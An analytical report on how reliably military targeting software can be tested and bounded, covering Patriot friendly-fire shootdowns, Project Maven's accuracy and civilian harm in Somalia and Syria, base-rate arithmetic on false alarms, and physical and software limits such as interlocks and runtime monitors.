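Civil aviation sets a much stricter standard, on the order of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how much testing it would take to confirm such a rate. It considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait on average more than a million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

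They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment they cite, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% to below 0.1% of inputs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often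 than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are harder than others. Two recognition programs from different companies may both misidentify a lorry carrying pipes.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion about testing. If a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and the observer has no other evidence, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only 50:50. Someone who wants an even chance of a million trouble-free hours but can test for only 1,000 must therefore have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins. They also show how slowly debugging improves reliability. In one command and control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems that they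 cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. If 5,000 offices use the same program around the clock, each of those faults will appear about once a year.

These arguments concern extreme reliability in software that controls something continuously, such as an aircraft in flight, so they apply only partly to targeting software. Butler and Finelli accept that testing becomes feasible when a system handles few inputs in service and testers can run through them quickly. A program that needs a tenth of a second per photograph can process 30,000 of them in under an hour. Establishing what each photograph really shows is slower, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers often takes longer than producing them.

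In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, the British defence scientist Ashmore (2014) argues against abandoning attempts to quantify reliability. He says that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that teams which merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini do not dispute that modest levels of reliability are measurable. They cite British nuclear power guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A similar limit would make sense for targeting software. A commander can ask for test evidence that supports a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands. If the mission needs a lower rate, it has to be achieved with a separate safeguard, such as a runtime monitor that stops the program when it leaves set limits.

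### Simulation, updates and retraining

The rule of three works only if the trials resemble the conditions in which troops will use the system. A team can easily run a million simulated trials, but they include only the situations that the programmers built into the simulator. Suppose that 1% of real targets stand beside something the simulator leaves out, such as a market that opens at dawn, and that the program fails on one in 20 of those. Its real failure rate is then 1 in 2,000, however many simulated trials it passes. Engineers can check and learn from a failure that they find in simulation, but a run without failures is little evidence of how the program will handle situations that the simulator leaves out. To use simulation as evidence of a low failure rate, a team needs some real cases to compare it with, and recordings from combat are especially valuable for this. The Israeli recordings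 of the Patriot provided real cases for a system whose designers had planned for slower targets and shorter runs.

Evidence also loses value when the software changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. They report that in some large, old systems, a repair eventually becomes as likely to make things worse as better. The Patriot's software changed six times during the war, and according to Skeel, one of its modifications turned a harmless inaccuracy into a dangerous one.

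If a repair changes one isolated routine, most of the evidence from earlier tests probably still holds. But retraining a recognition model can change its response to every image, including images that the old version labelled correctly. Testers can rerun the old cases (regression testing), but this covers only situations they have already thought of. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials restarts at zero after retraining. A team that issues a new model every week and runs 1,000 fresh trials on each can never claim a failure rate much better than 1 in 300. This is a reason to keep urgent repairs small and to retrain less often than the technology allows, but not to refuse updates, since the soldiers at Dhahran died while a correction was on its way.

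### American test rules and the office that oversees them

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main American rules for testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions. Testers must keep a set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. This set must represent real operations and include situations missing from the training data. Simulations need formal approval, which must focus on how faithfully they represent the system and its environment. Each system's test plan must state how often the developers retrain the model and which tests must follow. After the system enters service, testers must help monitor it and watch for changes in the incoming data.

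The manual sets no standard number of trials, and the test organisations decide how many are enough. As issued in December 2024, it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The department intended to add them once test procedures had matured. The large language models in Maven are generative AI, so these rules do not cover the part of the system that is hardest to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, but it is not binding.

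The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued the manual. Congress requires the Pentagon to have this office, which checks the tests that the armed services run on their own weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that his memo cited "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help to field the best systems quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year.

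Critics replied that the office exists because the services had not tested their weapons adequately. In a letter published by her office (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren told Hegseth that the decision would lead to service members' deaths. The memo also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, and the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight questioned in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025) whether the remaining staff could do everything the law requires. Former officials were less alarmed, telling Defense One in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer.

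The Pentagon has since reversed part of the cut. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the test office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several causes. The services still test the programs that left the list. But the AI manual lets the test office approve or refuse exceptions only for programs on the list, so a program that has left it can depart from the manual without the office's consent.

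## How machines classify targets, and how often they are wrong

A targeting program sorts what its sensors detect into categories such as "missile", "aircraft" or "launcher". It makes some mistakes whether it follows written criteria or learned ones.

### Written rules: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, two days after the invasion of Iraq began, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the soldiers fired to protect themselves. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the computer had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The same kind of error could kill the passengers of a civilian plane.

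The Patriot's software compared each radar track with written criteria, such as how the object was flying, without machine learning. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered the many models used worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base.

Identification friend or foe should have prevented the mistake, but either the jet's transponder failed or the battery could not receive its reply. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio link and had incomplete information about the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry also criticised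 their training, which had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. In the F/A-18 case, the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 CNA report that Brookings quotes.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. The Army had expected heavy missile attacks, so it let the batteries work largely automatically. In the first 30 days of the war, Patriots might have been expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft made 41,000 flights. A system that detected all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would still raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. The board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot's main actions.

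By 2020, the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, the operator could choose either mode, and crews typically used the automatic one. This rule would not necessarily have saved either jet, because the mode depends on the computer's label, and the computer had labelled one jet an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile. A safeguard against misclassification has to work independently of that label, for instance by checking a track against the flight plans of friendly aircraft.

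### How a program learns to recognise a target

Engineers could at least read the Patriot's criteria and tighten them, but they cannot do this with a learned model. People prepare the model's training images by drawing a box around each object and recording what it is. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*.

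The model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions. For each training picture, the formula gives every possible label a score. The training software compares these scores with the label a person recorded, and changes the numbers slightly so that the correct label would score higher next time. It repeats this until the scores are mostly right.

The model can end up using anything that separates the labels in its training pictures. If most of the launcher photographs show desert, sand may raise the "launcher" score as much as the launching rails do. The model will then do well on test pictures from the same desert, and its developers may not notice the problem until someone uses it in a forest.

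The scores also look more informative than they are. Many models scale them to add up to 1, so a lorry loaded with pipes might score 0.7 for "launcher", 0.2 for "lorry" and 0.1 for "bus", and the screen might show "launcher, 70%". That number is a real probability only if about 70% of the objects that score 0.7 for "launcher" are launchers. Engineers call a model with this property calibrated, and they have to check for it under the conditions in which troops will use the model. If the model has only those three labels, its scores for a combine harvester must still add up to 1, so at least one wrong label gets a third or more.

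In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence, according to Military Times. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and said the Air Force had trained it on the wrong data. Trusting only detections with confidence scores above 80% would not have protected an officer from these errors.

### When the battlefield differs from the training pictures

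Maven's models had a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Few people collecting training images of tanks would think to include wrecked ones. A program that cannot recognise a wreck may direct a second missile at it while rescuers are nearby.

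Camouflage also causes automatic targeting systems to miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for the Ukrainian front, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets there because the rest are hidden. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets in the open. His company and the other Ukrainian drone makers that spoke to the outlet leave the final strike decision to an operator.

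Hidden targets mostly cause misses, which don't directly endanger civilians. Mistaking something else for a target is more dangerous. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated on video an algorithm that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The video also showed a man walking in a car park and a tree marked as identical targets, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. The article is about a UNIDIR report by Arthur Holland Michel, who argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited data engineers use to build and test a system.

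These errors are much easier to manage when testing finds them first. If testers find that a camera confuses trees with people, they can warn the soldiers who will use it. But if nobody has tested an infrared sensor near hot radiators, and it mistakes a cluster of them for a group of people, the soldiers have no reason to doubt it until after the attack. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Researchers got one recognition program to identify an apple as an iPod by sticking a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to the apple.

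One remedy is to collect local pictures and retrain the model, but much of the test evidence for the old version would then no longer apply. An easier one is to record the locations, weather and sensors with which testers checked each model, and to hide its labels in any other conditions. Soldiers would lose some useful detections on the first day in a new country, but the loss would be small at a success rate of 30%.

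### Why most alarms can be false

Even a program that works as well in the field as it did in testing can be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags as military. Suppose it examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and it detects 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. It would then flag 90 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones.

```
military vehicles flagged:     100 × 0.90   =  90
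civilian vehicles flagged:   9,900 × 0.02   = 198
share of flags that are right:  90 / (90 + 198) ≈ 31%
```

More than two-thirds of the vehicles the program flags are civilian, although it wrongly flags only one civilian vehicle in 50. This happens because the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the program examines, is low. There are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one, so the small percentage of civilian vehicles it flags outnumbers the large percentage of military vehicles it flags.

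If the same program examines 10,000 vehicles near a front line, half of them military, it flags 4,500 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, so about 98% of its flags are correct. In a city where only ten of the 10,000 vehicles are military, about 4% of its flags are correct. A commander who learned to trust the program's flags at the front would therefore trust them far too much in the city, even if its error rates stayed the same.

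Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, the score an object needs before the program flags it. The program then misses more real targets. These invented figures show the trade for the original 10,000 vehicles:

| Threshold | Military vehicles flagged | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% |
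| Medium | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| Very high | 40 | 60 | 2 | 95% |

The right threshold depends on what happens after the system flags a vehicle. If a drone only takes a closer look, a low threshold is reasonable, because a false alarm wastes some flying time. The medium threshold already cuts the number of vehicles analysts have to check from 10,000 to 288. If a flag leads directly to an attack, the attacks kill people in two civilian vehicles for every 40 military ones, even at the very high threshold. An army that first uses flags for surveillance and later for attacks has to choose the threshold again.

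The very high setting is also hard to verify. It wrongly flags about one civilian vehicle in 5,000. By the rule of three, testers would need to run it on around 15,000 civilian vehicles with no false alarms to support that rate.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If a program checks the same civilian lorry once a day, with a 2% chance of error each time, it has about a 45% chance of flagging the lorry at least once in 30 days, assuming the errors are independent. Requiring flags on several days would remove most random errors, but would not protect the driver of a lorry that looks like a launcher every day.

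The same arithmetic applies to programs that classify people, such as Lavender, which the Israeli army has used to mark suspected militants. Automation bias is dangerous here because, by this arithmetic, an officer who accepts every flag at the medium setting is wrong more often than right.

### How accurate Maven has been

The base-rate example also shows that a single accuracy figure can be misleading. The program labels 97.9% of all vehicles correctly, but a program that called every vehicle civilian would score 99% without identifying any targets.

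The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven's models correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and the models' accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are more than two years old. They also don't show how often the models labelled a civilian object as a military one, which is what a commander most needs to know. A model's accuracy could be 60% whether most of its errors were missed targets or false ones.

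Earlier versions of Maven were less accurate. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an investigation in The Intercept, reports that the first models were right less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%.

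The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises. It also writes that Maven's recognition models are only one of the platform's many data feeds. An analyst can therefore sometimes catch a wrong label by comparing it with radar or an intercepted call, so the models' error rate is not the same as the error rate of the strikes.

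*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, argues that computer vision is technically mature and that American intelligence agencies still depend too heavily on people looking at images. The two functions it calls proven, detecting changes from a known baseline and monitoring objects persistently, are both easier than deciding whom to attack. A program can correctly report that six new lorries have arrived at a farm without anyone knowing whether they carry rockets or grain.

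There is still a strong argument for using a program that is less accurate than a person. One satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. An analyst's 84% accuracy does not help with images that nobody reviews. During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom human screeners had missed. People also make fatal mistakes without AI. A US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians, and Maven played no part in it. A member of the Maven team later claimed that its software would have saved them if it had been running on the drone's video feed. The Pentagon could test that claim by running the software on the recorded video and on many other recordings, including some in which the people on the ground were fighters.

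A buyer should therefore ask for both the share of real targets missed and the share of each kind of civilian object wrongly flagged, broken down by terrain, weather and sensor. With these figures and a rough estimate of the base rate, a staff officer can work out how many of the next day's flags are likely to be wrong.

### The Barisha strike

A strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can still contribute to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving Barakat, a farm labourer, home from work at an olive press. Helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

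Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's software detected a vehicle the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi treats the vehicle as Barakat's. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

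If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Nothing made public shows that Maven was also used to judge whether the people inside were a threat, which is a separate question. The detection may still have led to the deaths, because the commander could not have attacked a vehicle that nobody had noticed. If armed forces counted only recognition errors, they would record Barisha as a success. To learn how AI affects civilians, they also have to record what people did after each detection.

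### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, which records civilian harm from air strikes, published a comparison of US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the investigation on Airwars' site, cites Manson's reporting that Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Deaths per strike are calculated here from the other figures.

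| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. The higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

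The higher rate of harm could partly be chance. The reported proportions correspond to about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and at least 31 of the 153 later ones. If the true risk per strike had not changed, a difference this large would still occur roughly one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance, and its cause is harder to determine.

US rules for strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Until then, US forces could generally attack suspected members of the militant group Al Shabab only if they judged them a threat to the United States. The new directive let US forces kill anyone they believed to be a member, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record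 levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) explains that the government also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and required less certainty about civilian casualties. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the number of deaths per strike without any AI.

The timing also suggests that the rules were the cause. The United States carried out at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's number, according to a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count (Purkiss, 2018). Maven was in Somalia for only about the last month of that year. The figure combines two countries, so it does not give the exact pattern in Somalia, but it shows that the American campaign was growing quickly before Maven could have affected it.

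It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven after it arrived. Kraus writes that the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, but later found that it sometimes helped them detect people and vehicles. The "after" period therefore includes time when Maven was installed but switched off.

The casualty counts are uncertain too. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' minimum for Somalia as 71 deaths since 2007, while US Africa Command admitted two. The new comparison's minimum for four years alone is 104, so Airwars has evidently raised its counts since then. If local reporting improved after 2017, some of the apparent increase in harm may reflect better recording.

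The investigators acknowledge that the looser rules and the growing use of private contractors were also factors, and that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. They make the narrower claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but the looser rules could have hidden a real benefit. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, which the figures cannot confirm.

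It would be better to compare the nine months from March 2017, when the rules were looser but Maven was not yet in use, with the months after Maven arrived. This would hold the main rule change roughly constant, although nine months of strikes may be too few to give a clear result. The best evidence would be a record for each strike of whether software found the target, what label it gave, and who checked it.

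The US military may not keep reliable records of AI use in strikes. After US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a senior official at US Central Command said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets, according to Airwars. The strikes killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When later asked about the use of AI in those strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

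### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo there, reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating fighters and supply convoys in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. Because of this report, news stories have often described Libya as the place where an autonomous drone first hunted people.

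The panel reported that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and described what it could do. It did not identify any particular attack in which the drone chose its own target, or name anyone killed that way. Its wording also leaves open whether ordinary remotely controlled drones carried out the attacks. The manufacturer, STM, has said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button, though a company accused of selling such a weapon has a reason to deny it.

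Anyone claiming that a Kargu-2 drone killed civilians on its own would need to identify the victims, the place and the date, and link wreckage at the site to the drone. They would also need flight data or an operator's testimony to show whether it was operating autonomously, because the damage would look the same if a person had guided it.

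## Limits that contain a failure once it happens

Hazard analysis covers only the faults that somebody thought of, and testing can rarely demonstrate a failure rate much lower than one in 10,000 uses. An armed force should therefore expect some fault to survive and limit beforehand the harm it could do. Operating limits restrict a weapon regardless of which target its software selects. For example, a munition with three minutes of fuel cannot reach a town 50 kilometres away, even if its recognition program misidentifies every house there as a launcher.

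### Area and time

Suppose that a munition flies at 100 km/h and can go in any direction after launch. The area it can reach is a circle around the launch point:

```
30 minutes:  100 × 0.50 = 50 km    area = π × 50² ≈ 7,850 km²
 3 minutes:  100 × 0.05 =  5 km    area = π × 5²  ≈    79 km²
```

Cutting the flying time to a tenth cuts the area within reach to a hundredth. Staff can check 79 square kilometres for schools, clinics and people fleeing along the roads, but they could hardly do the same for an area three times the size of Luxembourg. A short flight also leaves less time for the situation to change after the check.

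The drawback is a shorter search. If the munition's camera covers a strip one kilometre wide, it can search 50 square kilometres in half an hour but only five in three minutes. Five square kilometres is enough if the commander knows roughly where the target is. The launch crew must also work within five kilometres of the target.

A commander can also draw a boundary that the munition may not cross, and exclude a circle around each hospital inside it. This fails if someone enters the boundary incorrectly, or if an enemy fakes the satellite signals the munition uses to find its position. A time limit is harder to defeat when it is set by the amount of fuel on board, because the munition cannot keep flying once the tank is empty, even if all its computers have failed.

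Location matters as much as the size of the area. CNA points out that civilians are rare or easy to identify underwater and in air defence, and suggests that armed forces try autonomous weapons there before moving to harder settings.

### Target type and number of shots

A weapon that homes in only on radar signals will not target a crowd of people. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a Washington think tank study, Scharre (2016) considers weapons that target people more hazardous to civilians than ones that target only tanks or radars. But an enemy can escape a radar-seeking weapon by switching the radar off, and civilian airports and ships use radar too. Limiting the target type also gives little protection if the system might misclassify what it detects. In 2003, two friendly jets met the criteria that Patriot crews used to identify missiles.

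A limit on the number of shots works even when the target label is wrong. Suppose a drone carries eight missiles and can attack every two minutes. If its operator needs six minutes to realise that it is attacking the wrong objects and stop it, it will make about three wrong attacks. Loading four missiles instead of eight changes nothing, because the operator stops the drone after the third attack. Loading one missile prevents two of the three attacks, but the drone must then return to base after every shot. If 40 drones share the fault, they will make about 120 wrong attacks with full loads and 40 with one missile each. The limit should be physical where possible, since a software counter may reset when the computer restarts.

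### Arming conditions and the Danish Harpoon

An interlock blocks an action until separate conditions are met. A ship's missile might require a turned key, a launch command and a signal that it has left the ship before its warhead can explode. If each condition has a one-in-1,000 chance of being met by mistake, and the three are independent, the chance of all three being met by mistake is one in a billion. But if one circuit board handles all three signals, and has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a way that sends them all, the chance is about one in 10,000. Extra conditions slow down a crew under attack, and a jammed switch can stop them from firing.

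On 6 September 1982 the Danish frigate Peder Skram was sailing to a NATO exercise while Commander Henning Olsen, the navy's leading expert on the Harpoon anti-ship missile, tested the ship's missile system after replacing several parts. At 11:28 a live Harpoon left its launcher. It flew 34 kilometres at low altitude, passing a loaded car ferry and cutting power lines. Four minutes later it exploded among holiday cottages at Lumsaas, destroying four and damaging about 130 others. According to Balsved's *Missile Incident at Lumsaas*, a retired couple about 100 metres away escaped unhurt.

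According to the official manuals, nobody could launch a Harpoon without turning a special key in the control panel. The key was in the captain's safe at the time, so a launch signal must have reached the missile by a route the key did not block.

Danish officials disagreed about who was to blame. The naval prosecutor told Olsen that the cause was technical, but a week later the admiral in charge of naval equipment called it human error. Olsen admitted that he might have ignored blinking lights that should have made him stop the test. A court of inquiry held him solely responsible. A second inquiry in 1984 still blamed him but, according to Balsved, reduced the charges to almost nothing. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, later paid Denmark the same amount the government had paid the cottage owners.

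The Danish parliament debated the missiles in March 1984, and its official record, Folketingstidende's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om fjernelse af ukontrollable missiler* (1984), gives the defence minister's view. He took no side on who was guilty, but said that safety had not been good enough because a missile had launched when it should not have. He also confirmed that a German report had identified a weak point in the design, although he objected to calling it a design fault. Whether Olsen was guilty matters less to a designer than it did to the courts, because if a technician can launch a missile by overlooking a blinking light, the key is not an adequate safeguard.

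On the evening of the accident, the navy's Harpoon units disconnected the ignition cables. This interlock is crude but strong, because no software fault can send current through a disconnected cable. The drawback is that a ship cannot fire its Harpoons until somebody reconnects the cables.

Separate conditions for the rocket motor and the warhead also help contain a failure. In 2024 the booster of a Harpoon missile on another Danish frigate, the Niels Juel, activated during a test in port, and the crew could not switch it off. The Associated Press' *Denmark says a navy missile with a tech error might launch unintentionally* reports that the military warned the missile might launch but said it would not explode.

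### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns were firing at ground targets at South Africa's Lohatla training centre. They stood in a row, 20 metres apart. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When the crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. A gun that turns out of control can hit anyone within range, including civilians.

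Defence minister Lekota told parliament that the gun had fired 15 to 20 shots in less than a second (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. At either rate, nobody could have reacted in time. Lekota explained that in electric mode a computer keeps the barrels within set boundaries, while in manual mode the crew clamps them in position. The guns were in manual mode that day, so keeping the barrels within those boundaries depended on the clamp.

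Some people suspected the software at first. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for the air defence artillery in the 1990s, told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun swinging, but it knocked the poles down. Young thought that both the software and the interlocks had probably failed. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) cites an expert from the defence publisher Jane's who considered a mechanical failure more likely and suggested that a jammed shell had set off the ammunition.

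The military's board of inquiry found a different mechanical cause, a broken connection between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun, and the lever that selects the hand motor. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, according to Semono's *Lekota* (2008). The police also ruled out a software fault. The mechanical explanation is better supported because of the broken parts, whereas Young was reasoning from earlier trials and had not examined this gun. However, a week before the minister announced the findings, an opposition party was still demanding the board's full report, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008).

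Young later said the available information suggested that the gun had no end stops in place. End stops keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power if it reaches the limit. They would have protected the other crews whether a pin or the software had failed. But an anti-aircraft gun may have to turn in any direction in combat, so crews may remove the stops and then forget to refit them for training.

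Both accidents had a precedent that the users did not know about. In July 1981 the American destroyer USS Coontz accidentally launched a Harpoon during a very similar test, and McDonnell Douglas then warned the US Navy about the risk of departing from the manual. The Danish navy had not heard of it. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. A buyer can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the manufacturer to report every such failure, wherever it happens.

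### Abort, lost links and self-destruction

The crew of the Peder Skram realised almost at once that a missile had left the ship, but for four minutes they could only wait to learn where it would land. With an abort command, they could have sent it into the sea in that time. The missile would have needed a radio receiver to accept the command. A receiver adds cost, and an enemy could jam it or send it false commands.

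An abort command is also useless until somebody realises that something is wrong. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open, because its indicator light had failed too. An officer watching a drone's own target labels could miss an error in the same way, since a civilian lorry mislabelled "launcher" looks like a success on the screen.

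Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it loses its radio link. It can fly home, circle and wait, or carry on with its mission. Flying home prevents it from attacking without supervision, but lets an enemy defeat it with a jammer. If it carries on, jamming removes the operator's control just when the fighting is most confused. A compromise is to let it finish an attack that a person has already approved but not start a new one. The compromise fails if the weapon needs satellite navigation to get home and the enemy is jamming that too.

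A self-destruct device is meant to destroy a munition that finds no target, or that lands without exploding and could kill a farmer months later. The force loses a weapon it might have recovered, and the device sometimes fails. If it fails in 1% of munitions, a force that launches 1,000 and hits nothing leaves ten live ones behind. The explosion can also hurt people below, so a munition that can still fly should first move to empty ground.

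### A simple program that limits a complex one

Engineers can enforce some of these limits with a runtime monitor, a small program that watches a complex program and takes over when the complex program leaves set limits. The Simplex design is a standard way to build such a monitor. For example, a monitor could keep a drone flying at 100 km/h inside a box five kilometres square.

1. A complex controller flies the drone. It may be a learned program that searches well but that nobody can fully check.
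2. A simple controller stands ready. It can do only one thing, which is to turn the drone back towards the middle of the box. Engineers can read all of its code and test it thoroughly.
3. A monitor compares the drone's position with the edge of the box once a second.
4. A switching rule sets the moment at which the simple controller takes over. It has to act while there is still room to turn.

The last step needs a calculation. For a drone flying straight at the edge, the margin could be:

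```
room to turn (30° bank at 100 km/h):        136 m
distance flown between two checks:           28 m
error in the measured position:              20 m
drift in a 10 m/s wind during the turn:      77 m
total:                                      261 m
```

A careful team might switch controllers at 300 metres, which leaves 77% of the box for normal searching. The rule also has to keep the complex controller off until the drone is well inside the box, or the two controllers could keep taking over from each other at the edge.

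With this design, engineers can keep the drone in the box without proving anything about the learned program. They need to be sure only of the monitor, the switch, the simple controller and the equipment these depend on. If the monitor uses the same satellite receiver as the complex controller, a faked signal will give both a false position. The monitor should also run on its own computer. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computer systems shut down. A monitor running on those systems would have shut down too.

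### The ground-collision system

The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement to stop fighter pilots from flying into the ground. In its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot has the role of the complex controller. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, the software rolls the jet upright and pulls it up.

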